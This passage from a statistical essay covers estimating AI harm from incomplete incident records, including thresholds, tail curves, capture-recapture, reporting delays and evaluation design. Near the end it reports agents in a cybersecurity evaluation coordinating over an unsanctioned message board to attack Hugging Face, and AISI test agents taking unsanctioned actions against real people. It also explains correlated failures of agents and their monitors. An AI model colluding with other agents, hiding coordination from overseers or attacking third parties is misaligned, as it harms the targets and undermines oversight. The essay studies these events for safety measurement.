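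The record misses 94 percent of the incidents but includes most of the damage. With an exponent of 1.2, losses above 10,000 dollars account for about 63 percent of the expected total. A threshold is therefore less of a problem for estimating how much damage AI causes than for estimating how often it causes damage.

#### A different curve

The range of 2,160 to 4,650 assumes that the Pareto curve holds even below 10,000 dollars, where there are no data. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, can fit the same record almost as well. The lognormal below has a median of about 120 dollars, and the natural logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 2.2.

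| Damage | Incidents under the Pareto | Incidents under the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Above $100,000 | 13 | 10 |
| Above $50,000 | 29 | 28 |
| Above $20,000 | 87 | 91 |
| Above $10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Above $1,000 | 3,170 | 1,500 |
| Any amount | 3,170 | 8,800 |

The Pareto and lognormal curves are so similar above the threshold that 200 records would often be too few to tell which fits better, but below it they differ by a factor of two or more. The lognormal's estimate of 1,500 incidents above 1,000 dollars is well outside the Pareto's margin of error, because that margin covers only errors in the exponent, not in the choice of curve.

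The analyst can partly check the Pareto curve by pretending the threshold was 20,000 dollars. If the exponent again came out at 1.2, a curve fitted only to the 87 losses above that level and extended down to 10,000 dollars would predict about 200 losses above 10,000, with a range of roughly 170 to 240. The analyst can compare this prediction with the regulator's record. A large error would be a good reason to reject the curve, but the lognormal would have predicted about 192, so passing the check would not show which curve to use. The check also extends the curve only by a factor of two, while the estimate of the total extends it by a factor of ten.

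More records would help distinguish these two curves above the threshold, but they could not rule out a change in the pattern below it. Small failures may be common because users make many small requests, or rare because companies have already fixed the kinds of failure that cause small losses. The most direct test would be to look for small incidents in a sample of ordinary use. Finding even a few dozen would probably be more informative than another thousand reports of large ones.

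### When the threshold moves

If the regulator halved the threshold to 5,000 dollars, the Pareto curve predicts that the number of reports would rise by a factor of

2^1.2 ≈ 2.3

The count would rise from 200 to about 460 with no change in harm. Doubling the threshold to 20,000 dollars would reduce the count from 200 to 87.

When both thresholds are known, the analyst can count only the incidents above the higher threshold in both periods. This discards some data, but the comparison no longer depends on the curve.

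Inflation can also lower a threshold without anyone changing the rule. If prices rise by 3 percent a year for ten years, a fixed threshold of 10,000 dollars falls by about a quarter in real terms. With an exponent of 1.2, the number of reports would grow by 43 percent even if real losses stayed the same. Converting the recorded losses to first-year prices corrects this only if the analyst also drops those that then fall below 10,000 dollars.

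Growth in the number of users has a similar effect when severity means the number of people an incident affects. Suppose a company's user base doubles, so every faulty update reaches twice as many people. If incident sizes follow the same Pareto curve, 2.3 times as many incidents will pass a threshold such as California's 50 people, although faulty updates are no more frequent. The rise in incidents above the threshold reflects a real increase in the number of people harmed.

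Adding a new group of reporters can also lower the threshold. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including aviation. In the Federal Aviation Administration's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, about 7 percent of reports came from air traffic employees. If the agency had added this group halfway through a period, the recorded count could then have risen by about 7 or 8 percent with no change in the number of collisions.

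The EU thresholds could move in the same way when the Commission publishes its final guidance. If companies then read "serious harm" more broadly, reports will rise at once. If each report recorded the extent of the harm as well as its category, analysts could apply one definition to reports from before and after the guidance.

### What the record shows without a guess about small harms

We can estimate the rate of harm above the threshold without a curve. If the 200 incidents happened over 10 million agent runs, the rate of incidents causing more than $10,000 of damage is 20 per million runs. If the incidents are independent, the 95 percent interval is about 17 to 23 per million. This is a valid harm rate for a narrower definition of harm, and it may be the more useful one for many decisions.

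The recorded incidents can also be used to estimate how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. Counting the incidents above a given size is the safest method, but there may be few to count. With 13 incidents above $100,000, the expected number could plausibly be from 7 to 22. Fitting a Pareto curve to all 200 recorded incidents narrows this range to about 8 to 19, because the smaller incidents also help determine the curve.

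Insurers and engineers usually fit a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, in what they call a peaks-over-threshold model. It describes the excess y, the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold:

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale of the excesses and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes an exponential curve, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. Our Pareto example has ξ = 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and a β of about 8,300 dollars.

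Analysts choose this distribution because of a theorem from the 1970s. For a very wide class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach a generalised Pareto as the threshold rises. The Pareto and lognormal curves above are both in this class, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them to model the largest losses. The theorem doesn't describe losses below the threshold, where the two curves disagree most.

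A legal threshold may be too low for the theorem to apply well. The analyst can choose a higher one and fit only the losses above it, but this leaves fewer losses to fit. A common check is to calculate the average excess above several thresholds and plot it against the threshold. If a generalised Pareto with ξ below 1 is right, the points should lie close to a straight line. With very heavy tails, though, a few enormous losses can make the plot hard to read.

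We estimate how often losses exceed some higher level by multiplying the rate above u by the probability from the formula. This works best for levels within or just beyond the range of the data. With 200 losses and an estimated ξ of 0.83, the 95 percent interval for ξ runs from about 0.58 to 1.09. That interval includes values of 1 or more, for which the theoretical average loss is infinite. In practice, the average would then keep jumping upwards as ever larger losses occurred. So the record gives a good estimate of how often large losses happen but a poor estimate of their average size.

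### When reporting becomes gradually more likely

Most AI incident records have no sharp cut-off. Journalists nearly always cover a death that a lawsuit blames on a chatbot, sometimes cover a large financial loss and rarely cover a small one. The reporting probability r(x) rises with severity, and the density of the recorded losses is

recorded density = f(x) × r(x) / [average of r over all losses]

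The record lets us estimate this combination, but not f and r separately.

Suppose 10,000 incidents each cause at least 1,000 dollars of damage and follow a Pareto curve with an exponent of 1.2. The chance of being reported is proportional to the square root of the damage until it reaches 100 percent:

| Damage | Chance of being reported |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3% |
| $10,000 | 10% |
| $100,000 | 32% |
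| $1,000,000 or more | 100% |

About 540 of the 10,000 incidents enter the record. Their sizes follow a Pareto curve almost exactly up to a million dollars, but with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 1.2. An analyst who saw losses as small as 1,000 dollars in the record might conclude that the threshold was 1,000 dollars and that there were only 540 incidents. The incidents would also seem much worse than they are, because about 3.7 percent of recorded incidents caused more than 100,000 dollars of damage, compared with 0.4 percent of all incidents.

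A model can fit the recorded data well and still be wrong, since 540 fully reported incidents with an exponent of 0.7 would produce almost the same data. The analyst needs information about r from another source. One option is to find a level above which nearly every event gets reported and use only the events above it. In this example that level would be a million dollars, and with an exponent of 1.2 only two or three of the 10,000 incidents would be that large.

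The other option is to measure the reporting probability directly, for example by checking how many of the incidents in a company's own logs also appear in the public record. This correction needs a reporting probability for each level of severity, not just an overall one. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft get reported, but to correct the distribution of damage, an analyst would need separate figures for collisions that wrecked an engine and collisions that did no damage.

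Publicity can change r from month to month. After a widely covered suicide linked to a chatbot, editors may run stories about less severe cases that they would have ignored. The number of reports then rises and their average severity falls, which would also happen if minor harms actually became more common.

### What banks and seismologists have learned

Banks have worked with recording thresholds for more than twenty years, because regulators let some of them use their own records of fraud, error and system failure to calculate how much capital to hold. The thresholds differ between banks and over time. International banking rules now set the minimum at 20,000 euros, twice the level many banks used in 2002.

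Baud, Frachot and Roncalli worked out in 2002 how to combine loss data from banks with different reporting thresholds, even when the thresholds are unknown. When they are known, the likelihood applies each bank's threshold to its own losses. Regulators could use the same method to pool reports from AI companies if each company stated its rule for deciding what to report.

Research on banks also shows that the direction of the error is not obvious. Chernobai, Menn and colleagues, in *Estimation of Operational Value-at-Risk in the Presence of Minimum Collection Thresholds* (2005), found that banks that ignored the threshold would hold too little capital. Baud, Frachot and Roncalli had warned of the opposite mistake, in a paper titled *How to Avoid Over-Estimating Capital Charge for Operational Risk?*

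Ignoring the threshold can make the final figure too high or too low, depending on the curve and on which parts of the calculation the bank corrects. Because small losses are missing, the typical loss looks too large and the number of losses looks too small. The fitted curve can also become too narrow. If the lognormal in our example is correct, about 1 in 1,070 losses above 10,000 dollars exceeds a million. An analyst who fitted an ordinary lognormal to the recorded losses, without correcting for the threshold, would estimate about 1 in 5 million.

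Earthquake catalogues have a soft threshold, because a network of sensors may detect a small earthquake nearby but miss one of the same size far away. Under the well-tested Gutenberg-Richter law, earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit decrease in magnitude, so the energy they release follows a Pareto distribution. Seismologists either estimate the magnitude above which their catalogue is complete and fit the law only to those earthquakes, or model the probability of detection as an S-shaped curve.

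Seismologists can sometimes check their extrapolations below a threshold. In 2019 Ross, Trugman and colleagues reanalysed ten years of recordings from Southern California with a more sensitive method and found 1.81 million earthquakes, about ten times as many as in the standard catalogue. The extra earthquakes were mostly very small, as the law predicts. An AI company that had kept its old logs could do something similar by searching them with a better detector.

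The threshold of an earthquake catalogue also rises temporarily after a large earthquake, because the shaking hides many small aftershocks. A large AI scandal could raise the threshold for recording smaller incidents by taking up journalists' time, or lower it by making journalists look for similar stories, so the direction of the change is not known in advance as it is with earthquakes.

#### AI harm has no agreed scale of severity

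These methods work better for banks and earthquakes than for AI harms because severity is a number that people can measure consistently. A bank can check a loss of 30,000 euros against its accounts, and seismologists calculate magnitudes from instrument readings. The EU definition of a serious incident includes deaths, damaged property and infringements of rights, but provides no common scale for comparing them. An analyst could invent one, but the exponent and the estimated total would depend on the scale chosen.

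Even within a single type of harm, it can be unclear how to measure severity. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. We could measure the severity by the number of images, the number of people shown in them or the distress of each person. If we counted images, the incident would be 24 times as severe after a day at that rate as after the first hour, but the number of people shown might grow much more slowly.

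Most AI incident records don't include a measured severity, so someone has to assign one afterwards. Booth describes a tool from Mylius and colleagues that uses a language model to read the news reports in the AI Incident Database and classify each incident by type of harm and severity. The tool had not been fully validated at the time. A model reading news reports may also rate an incident as more severe because it received more coverage. The severity score would then partly measure publicity, which also affects whether the incident enters the record.

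Random errors in estimated severity can raise the count even if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. More incidents fall just below the threshold than just above it, so more are wrongly included than wrongly excluded. If damage estimates are typically off by a factor of two and the exponent is 1.2, about 41 percent more incidents will appear to exceed the threshold than really do. Seismologists correct for this, but they can measure the size of their errors by comparing readings from many instruments.

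A safer approach for AI is to measure each type of harm separately, in a natural unit such as deaths or dollars. Each type would then have its own threshold, reporting probability and curve, but each curve would be fitted to fewer incidents. Some harms, such as infringements of rights, may have no unit that would let an analyst fit a curve.

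## How many harmful events are missing from every list?

Harmful events can be missing from a record for reasons unrelated to severity, and we can't tell from a single list how many are missing. Two lists give us some information, because we can count how many events on each list are missing from the other. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a population. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

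Suppose one list has 120 AI incidents from a particular year, another has 90, and 40 incidents are on both. The first list caught 40 of the 90 events on the second, or 44 percent. If it also caught 44 percent of all events, the total is

N = 120 / (40/90) = (120 × 90) / 40 = 270

The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 40 = 170 different events, so 100 of the estimated 270 events are on neither list. The 95 percent interval for the total is about 220 to 320, accounting only for chance.

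The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other.

### When the lists share their sources

We can write the number of unlisted events as x and sort all the events into four groups:

| | On the second list | Not on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 40 | 80 |
| Not on the first list | 50 | x |

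The odds ratio measures how strongly the lists depend on each other:

odds ratio = (40 × x) / (80 × 50)

If the lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and x is 100. If both lists rely on the same newspapers, a story that reaches one editor will probably reach the other, and the odds ratio will be above 1. With an odds ratio of 3, x is 300 and the total is 470. If the editors avoid duplicating each other's work and the odds ratio is 0.5, x is 50.

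We cannot determine from the two lists which of these is right. They provide only three numbers (40, 80 and 50), and estimating the total and each list's reporting probability uses all three.

For AI incidents, the odds ratio is probably above 1 because the main lists all rely on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor find and edit their entries differently. These differences may keep the odds ratio from being very high. A third list, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, also draws mainly on news and trade media, according to Richards and colleagues.

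Lists can also depend on each other without sharing any sources, because some events are easier to find than others. Suppose two editors work separately, and each list has a 60 percent chance of including each of 100 prominent events and a 5 percent chance of including each of 400 obscure ones. On average, each list has 80 events and 37 are on both, so the formula gives a total of 173 when the true total is 500.

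If we can tell the two kinds of event apart, we can apply the formula to each separately. The prominent events give 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 and the obscure ones give 20 × 20 / 1 = 400, both correct. But the second estimate depends on a single match, and if chance had produced two, the estimate would have been 200.

A better second list would come from a different kind of source, such as companies' own reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents from public databases with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, so the two lists would share fewer than 40 events. Companies also choose what to report based on what matters to investors, so the filings would include some kinds of harm more often than others.

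### What a third list adds

A third list lets us estimate the dependence between the first two. Suppose it has 75 events, which divide up as follows:

| | On the third list | Not on the third list |
|---|---|---|
| On both of the first two | 20 | 20 |
| On the first only | 20 | 60 |
| On the second only | 10 | 40 |
| On neither | 25 | x |

Every number in the middle column is known, so we can calculate the odds ratio between the first two lists among the events on the third:

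(20 × 25) / (20 × 10) = 2.5

If the odds ratio is the same among events that are not on the third list, then

x = 2.5 × (60 × 40) / 20 = 300

The three lists together contain 195 events, so the estimated total is 495, compared with 270 from two lists. The three-list estimate is much less precise, mainly because several of the groups are so small. From chance alone, the number of unlisted events could be anywhere from about 100 to 930.

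We still have to assume that the odds ratio of 2.5 applies to events outside the third list, and we cannot test this with the data. With a fourth list, we could check the assumption for events on that list, but we would need a similar assumption for events that are not on it. More lists that all depend on news coverage would help very little with events that journalists never hear about.

Some events have no chance of being on any list. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event. Harms that build up gradually, such as a loss of critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear in either. A thousand such cases would not change any of the seven known numbers in the table above. Capture-recapture estimates only the number of events that could have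 been listed.

Apparently no one has published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incident databases, but researchers have used the method for other events that are hard to record. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses data on which reporting systems recorded each fatal incident at sea. From these data, it estimates the number of unrecorded incidents separately for different groups of incidents, and how many people died in them. All of its reporting systems were active throughout the study period. An analyst of AI incidents would likewise have to exclude any years before all the lists had started, because events in those years could not have been recorded on every list.

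### Which records describe the same event?

The formula divides by the overlap, so small errors in matching records can change the estimate a lot. In the two-list example, 40 events are on both lists. If the analyst fails to recognize 10 of these matches, the estimated total rises from 270 to 360. If the analyst wrongly matches 10 pairs of different events, it falls to 216. If the first list has 20 duplicate entries, and the analyst counts them as new events found only there, the estimate rises to 315.

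Allmendinger and colleagues matched records across the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They first joined records that shared a news article or an AI Incident Database identifier. They then grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to identify which ones described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records separate in doubtful cases, because wrongly merging two incidents loses one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. That makes sense for a catalogue, but in capture-recapture the missed matches would make the overlap between lists too small and the estimated total too high.

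The result was 9,001 incidents, with 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. These totals don't show how many incidents were on more than one list. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, likewise removed duplicates from a collection of 1,331 incidents involving children and credited each incident to one source. Someone who used those figures for capture-recapture would find no overlap and have to divide by zero. Researchers who combine lists could avoid this by recording every list on which each incident appeared.

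Two records with similar wording may describe different events. For example, if two families sue over similar conversations with the same chatbot, their lawsuits may lead to nearly identical news stories. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), which proposes a way to link new reports to existing incidents automatically, explains that the AI Incident Database also recognizes "variants", events whose causes and harms are similar to those of an earlier incident.

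The definition of one event may also differ between lists. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, records a coordinated malware campaign once, however many victims it had. If a campaign had 50 victims and another list recorded each one separately, an analyst could count one match or 50.

Composite stories cause the same problem. Of the 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database for 2025, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests and three were composites. Only the six individual cases could be matched one to one with cases on another list. Their search of the OECD's monitor left three cases. If both searches used the same definition, the estimated total would be 18 if one case appeared on both lists, 9 if two did and 6 if all three did. With so few cases, the estimate depends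 almost entirely on decisions about individual records.

### Events that are not listed yet

Some events are missing only because nobody has reported them yet. Suppose 150 harmful events happen every month, and editors add 40 percent of them to a list within a month, 60 percent within two months, 80 percent within three, 90 percent within four and all of them within five. At the end of September, the list looks like this:

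| Month of the event | Share listed so far | Events listed | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 100% | 150 | 150 |
| June | 90% | 135 | 150 |
| July | 80% | 120 | 150 |
| August | 60% | 90 | 150 |
| September | 40% | 60 | 150 |

Harm has not changed since May, but the uncorrected counts have fallen by 60 percent. We correct each month's count by dividing it by the share of events that editors have usually listed by the time the events are that old. For September, this gives 60 / 0.4 = 150 events. Even if the 40 percent is exactly right, this estimate has a margin of error of about 30 events due to chance.

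Statisticians call this right truncation, because an event enters the data only if its delay is shorter than the time since it happened. Right truncation also makes the delays harder to measure. Of the 555 events listed so far, editors added 300, or 54 percent, within a month. This is higher than the true 40 percent because the slow cases from recent months are not on the list yet. An analyst who used 54 percent would estimate only 111 events for September.

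The remedy is to use only months that are old enough for each comparison. Of the events listed within two months, 60 in 90 were listed in the first month, and we can calculate this from every month except September. Similar calculations for longer delays give 90 in 120, 120 in 135 and 135 in 150. Multiplying these fractions gives the correct share:

60/90 × 90/120 × 120/135 × 135/150 = 40 percent

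This is the share of events listed within five months, the longest delay in the data. If a lawsuit two years later reveals another hundred events from May, the correction will have left them out.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applied a correction of this kind to the AI Incident Database. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay between incident and report was one day, the mean was 17 days, and 97.7 percent of reports came within four months. The paper adjusted the last four months of counts, multiplying the latest month's by up to five. That limit seems too high, because if half of the incidents are reported within a day, the latest month should need a factor of about two at most, unless editors take much longer to add reports than journalists take to write them. For driverless cars the mean delay was 170 days, so a recent fall in those incidents could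 take many months to confirm.

Many records don't contain the dates that such a correction needs. Allmendinger and colleagues found a start date for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. For the others they had to use the date in the database, which gives no information about the delay.

#### When the delays change

The correction assumes that editors add recent events as quickly as they added earlier ones. Suppose a database recruits more volunteers and begins to list 60 percent of events within a month instead of 40 percent. If there are still 150 events a month, the first count will be 90, and dividing it by the old 40 percent will give 225, so harm will seem to have risen by half. If volunteers leave instead and the share falls to 20 percent, the first count will be 30 and the corrected count 75, so harm will seem to have halved.

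At first, faster reporting looks the same as more harm. Analysts can tell them apart only in later months, when faster reporting leaves fewer late reports than the old pattern predicts. An analyst who needs an answer sooner can estimate the latest total under several plausible reporting delays. In the example, 90 events listed within a month would mean 225 events in total if the share listed that quickly were still 40 percent, and 150 if it had risen to 60 percent.

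Reporting delays for AI incidents have already changed a great deal. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 were often reported several years after they happened, because people identified them in retrospect. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* leaves the problem of changing delays to future work. It recommends legal deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days for reporting incidents. If a government introduced such deadlines, analysts would have to re-estimate the delays from the new reports, or they would mistake faster reporting for a surge in harm.

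Correcting for delay does not account for events that never reach the list. The paper compared the AI Incident Database's monthly count of driverless-car incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California. The correlation was only 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

If we can't estimate the reporting probability, we may still be able to put limits on it. Suppose a list has 200 events in one year and 400 in the next, and we are confident that it catches between 10 and 20 percent of events each year. The first year then had between 1,000 and 2,000 events, and the second between 2,000 and 4,000. The change from one year to the next was somewhere between

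2,000 / 2,000 = 1 and 4,000 / 1,000 = 4

Harm may have stayed the same or quadrupled. When the data support only a range like this, economists call it partial identification, and Charles Manski developed much of the theory. Srivastava and Sah suggest Manski's bounds as one way to learn from incident databases, whose recorded cases are not a random sample.

The range has no most likely value, because the data support the middle, 2.5, no more than they support 1.2 or 3.8. More reports of the same kind would not narrow the range. If the counts were 20,000 and 40,000, it would still run from 1 to 4. With counts as small as 200 and 400, we should also allow for chance, which widens the range to about 0.8 to 4.7.

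To narrow the range, we have to assume more. Each assumption has a visible effect:

| Assumption about the reporting probability | Change in harmful events |
|---|---|
| Between 10 and 20 percent each year | 1 to 4 times |
| The same, and it did not fall | 1 to 2 times |
| The same, and it changed by a factor of at most 1.25 | 1.6 to 2.5 times |
| The same in both years | 2 times |

Someone who thinks growing publicity made reporting more likely can accept the second row and reject the fourth. Readers can also combine the ranges with data on exposure. If use of the system tripled between the two years, the harm rate in the first row changed by a factor of between 0.33 and 1.33, so it could have risen or fallen. In the second row, the factor is between 0.33 and 0.67, so the harm rate fell.

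The assumption that reporting stays roughly constant can fail badly. In October 2023 the driverless-car company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Cruise's collision reports to California fell from six to eight a month to nearly zero. Yet the AI Incident Database's count for driverless cars was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The paper attributes this increase to media coverage.

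Without a lower limit on the probability that an event is reported, we can't set an upper limit on the number of events. The recorded number serves as the minimum, and Mengesha and colleagues rule out any smaller estimate of harm in their simulations. But it is a true minimum only if every entry describes a separate, real case of the harm in question. Three of their 12 self-harm entries, for example, were safety tests with no user at risk.

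### How drug regulators use incomplete reports

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a national authority. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured how many side effects go unreported. Researchers searched intensively for side effects in particular groups of patients, then checked how many of those side effects had been reported. In the median study, 94 percent had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

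The middle half of the studies implies reporting probabilities between 2 and 18 percent, a ninefold range, so it would be a mistake to treat the 94 percent as a constant and multiply every count of reports by about 17. If the reporting probability for AI incidents were equally uncertain in each year, a rise from 200 to 400 reports could reflect anything from a 78 percent fall in harmful events to an eighteenfold rise.

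The US Food and Drug Administration accordingly warns that its database of reports cannot be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives a similar warning about its own counts. Regulators use the reports to look for signals, which are patterns that deserve investigation. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a regulator has 500 reports about a drug, and 25 of them, or 5 percent, mention liver injury. Among reports about all other drugs, the share is 1 percent. The ratio is

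5% / 1% = 5

In 2001, British regulators proposed counting a ratio as a signal if it was at least 2, was based on at least three cases, and passed a statistical test to rule out chance.

The regulator can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people took the drug. Under-reporting also cancels out if it affects liver injury and other side effects in the same proportions for this drug as for the rest. But publicity can break that condition. If a news story doubled the reporting of liver injury for this drug alone, 50 of its 525 reports would be of liver injury, and the ratio would rise to 9.5 with no change in the drug's effects. A high ratio doesn't mean the side effect is common. The ratio would be 5 whether the drug injured one patient in 100 or one in a million, as long as the proportions of reports were the same.

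A signal in incomplete reports about a rotavirus vaccine for infants led to an estimated rate of harm. By July 1999 the US reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants, 12 of them within a week of a dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases within a week of a dose among all vaccinated infants. The reports would have suggested no added risk if they had been treated as a complete count. But officials knew that many cases would go unreported, and they advised doctors to stop giving the vaccine during the investigation. Researchers then compared infants who had the obstruction with similar infants without it, and found that the vaccine did raise the risk. Later estimates put the increase at roughly one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants.

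## Where do methods borrowed from medicine, insurance and engineering fail for AI?

Statistical methods from medicine depend on assumptions that often go unstated. In the rotavirus vaccine investigation, for example, researchers could take months because the vaccine did not change, one infant's bowel obstruction did not make another's more likely, and no infant behaved differently because a researcher was watching. AI systems can violate each of these assumptions, and testers can violate the further assumption that runs stop for reasons unrelated to their results.

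### Tests that stop for a reason

The Kaplan-Meier estimate fails if testers save money by abandoning scenarios in which the agent firmly refuses, or prevent damage by stopping runs that look about to go wrong.

For a sense of the error, take 100 scenarios with a cap of 50 attempts, half of which break with probability 0.05 per attempt and half with probability 0.001. Some runs are stopped after attempt 10, and the analyst treats them as ordinary censored runs. If the testers can tell the two groups apart perfectly, the estimates come out as follows:

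| Runs that the testers stop after attempt 10 | Estimated share broken by attempt 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Those that look safe | 90% |
| Those that look dangerous | 24% |

If runs that look safe are stopped early, the method overestimates the harm rate, because it assumes the stopped runs were as prone to harm as those that remain. It underestimates the rate if the runs stopped early are the ones that look dangerous. A fixed release date biases the estimate less, because it ends every run regardless of what the agent was doing, but it becomes a problem if managers bring the date forward because the results look good.

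Analysts sometimes do not know why test runs stopped. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many agents, from two batches with different start times, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know. An analyst could treat those runs as censored in the usual way if a computer fault ended them, but doing so would probably bias the estimate if someone ended them because of the attack.

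The easiest fix is to record why testers stopped each run. Kaur recommends that developers also register their sampling strategy and decision criteria before deciding on deployment. When the reason for stopping relates to risk, the analyst can report a range. In the example, counting the safe-looking runs first as unbroken and then as broken gives a range of 47 to 96 percent. Letting a random sample of those runs continue is better. If the testers stop 40 of 50 safe-looking runs and let 10 continue to the cap, they can count each of the 10 five times. This removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. Continuing a dangerous-looking run requires an environment where the agent can do no real damage.

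### Systems that change during the study

Insurers usually offer limited cover for a new risk and expand it as they collect claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents, because the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. An insurer that averages two years of claims is using data that is a year old on average, and task length would have grown eightfold over that year.

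It is hard to predict whether estimates based on old claims will be too high or too low. Trout and colleagues report that AI agents have become more accurate and better aligned on published benchmarks, while the worst incidents have become more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits in 2025. Estimates based on old claims might therefore be too high for the frequency of harm and too low for its severity.

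A long observation period can hide a recent change. If a chatbot's use is steady and its harm rate is 0.1 percent for eleven months, but a faulty update raises the rate to 1 percent in the twelfth, the annual average is 0.175 percent and the current rate is nearly six times as high.

Software engineers face a similar problem when they fix a fault and must decide whether earlier tests still count. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses reliability growth models, which use the times between failures to estimate how reliable a program has become after each fix. Most of these models assume that fixes work, or average out the ones that don't. But a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it might make the program. Running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way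 to gain confidence in the fix.

Even successful fixes bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one set of test data from a command and control system, engineers needed 6,380 units of running time to reach an estimated average of 289 units between failures, and 74,364 units to reach an average of 1,054. The running time needed rose from 22 to 70 times the average time between failures.

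This problem is probably worse for language models. A programmer can often fix one function without changing the rest of the code, but retraining a model to correct one behaviour can alter others, because they depend on many of the same weights. A model's users also change. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

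The basic fix is to label every trial and incident with the version of the model and its safeguards, and to start a new count when either changes. Developers can then compare the old and new versions by running the same tests on both. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use scores from performance evaluations when setting prices. A developer can evaluate the current version within days, whereas claims may take years to arrive. The insurer still has to find out how well the scores predict losses.

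### One failure or 700?

Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't change the odds of another's. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models for more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so a flaw in one model could cause losses at thousands of firms at once.

An insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 10 a year and will rarely see more than 20. If the firms are instead split equally among three AI providers, and each provider has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a flaw that causes a loss for all its customers, the expected number of losses is still 10 a year. But ten years of records, which cover 100,000 firm-years, cover only 30 provider-years, so there is a 97 percent chance that they show no losses at all. When a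 flaw does occur, about 3,300 firms will claim together.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much the choice of trial unit can matter. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, which would have made it fairly plausible to treat them as independent trials. But METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

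| Trial unit | Failures | Trials | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the message board | 700 | 1,200 | 58% |
| Agent launched | 700 | at least 20,000 | 3.5% or less |
| Evaluation | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, the 95 percent interval for their rate would be about 56 to 61 percent. If the whole evaluation counts as one observation, the interval is 2.5 to 100 percent. The wider interval seems more realistic for predicting the next evaluation, because the agents shared information and assigned one another work. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

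An ordinary design effect adjusts for similar results within known groups, but here the agents formed the group themselves during the test. A better correction is to count separate causes as well as separate failures, and to repeat the whole evaluation to estimate a rate. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track how many of their customers depend on each provider and estimate the losses from a shared failure.

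#### Why two safeguards may fail together

Engineers often protect a system with a backup. If two components each fail once in 100 uses, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this calculation doesn't work for software, even when separate teams write the two programs. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail too.

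The same reasoning applies to an AI agent and a second model that monitors it. If both fail on 10 percent of hard cases and never on easy ones, and 10 percent of cases are hard, each fails once in 100 cases overall. Both fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000 cases

This is ten times the rate that independence would predict. The overlap could be larger if the two models came from the same developer or learned from the same data. Testers should measure how often both models fail on the same case instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

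### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that its staff ran 122 times, across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The rate per run is

10 / 122 = 8.2 percent

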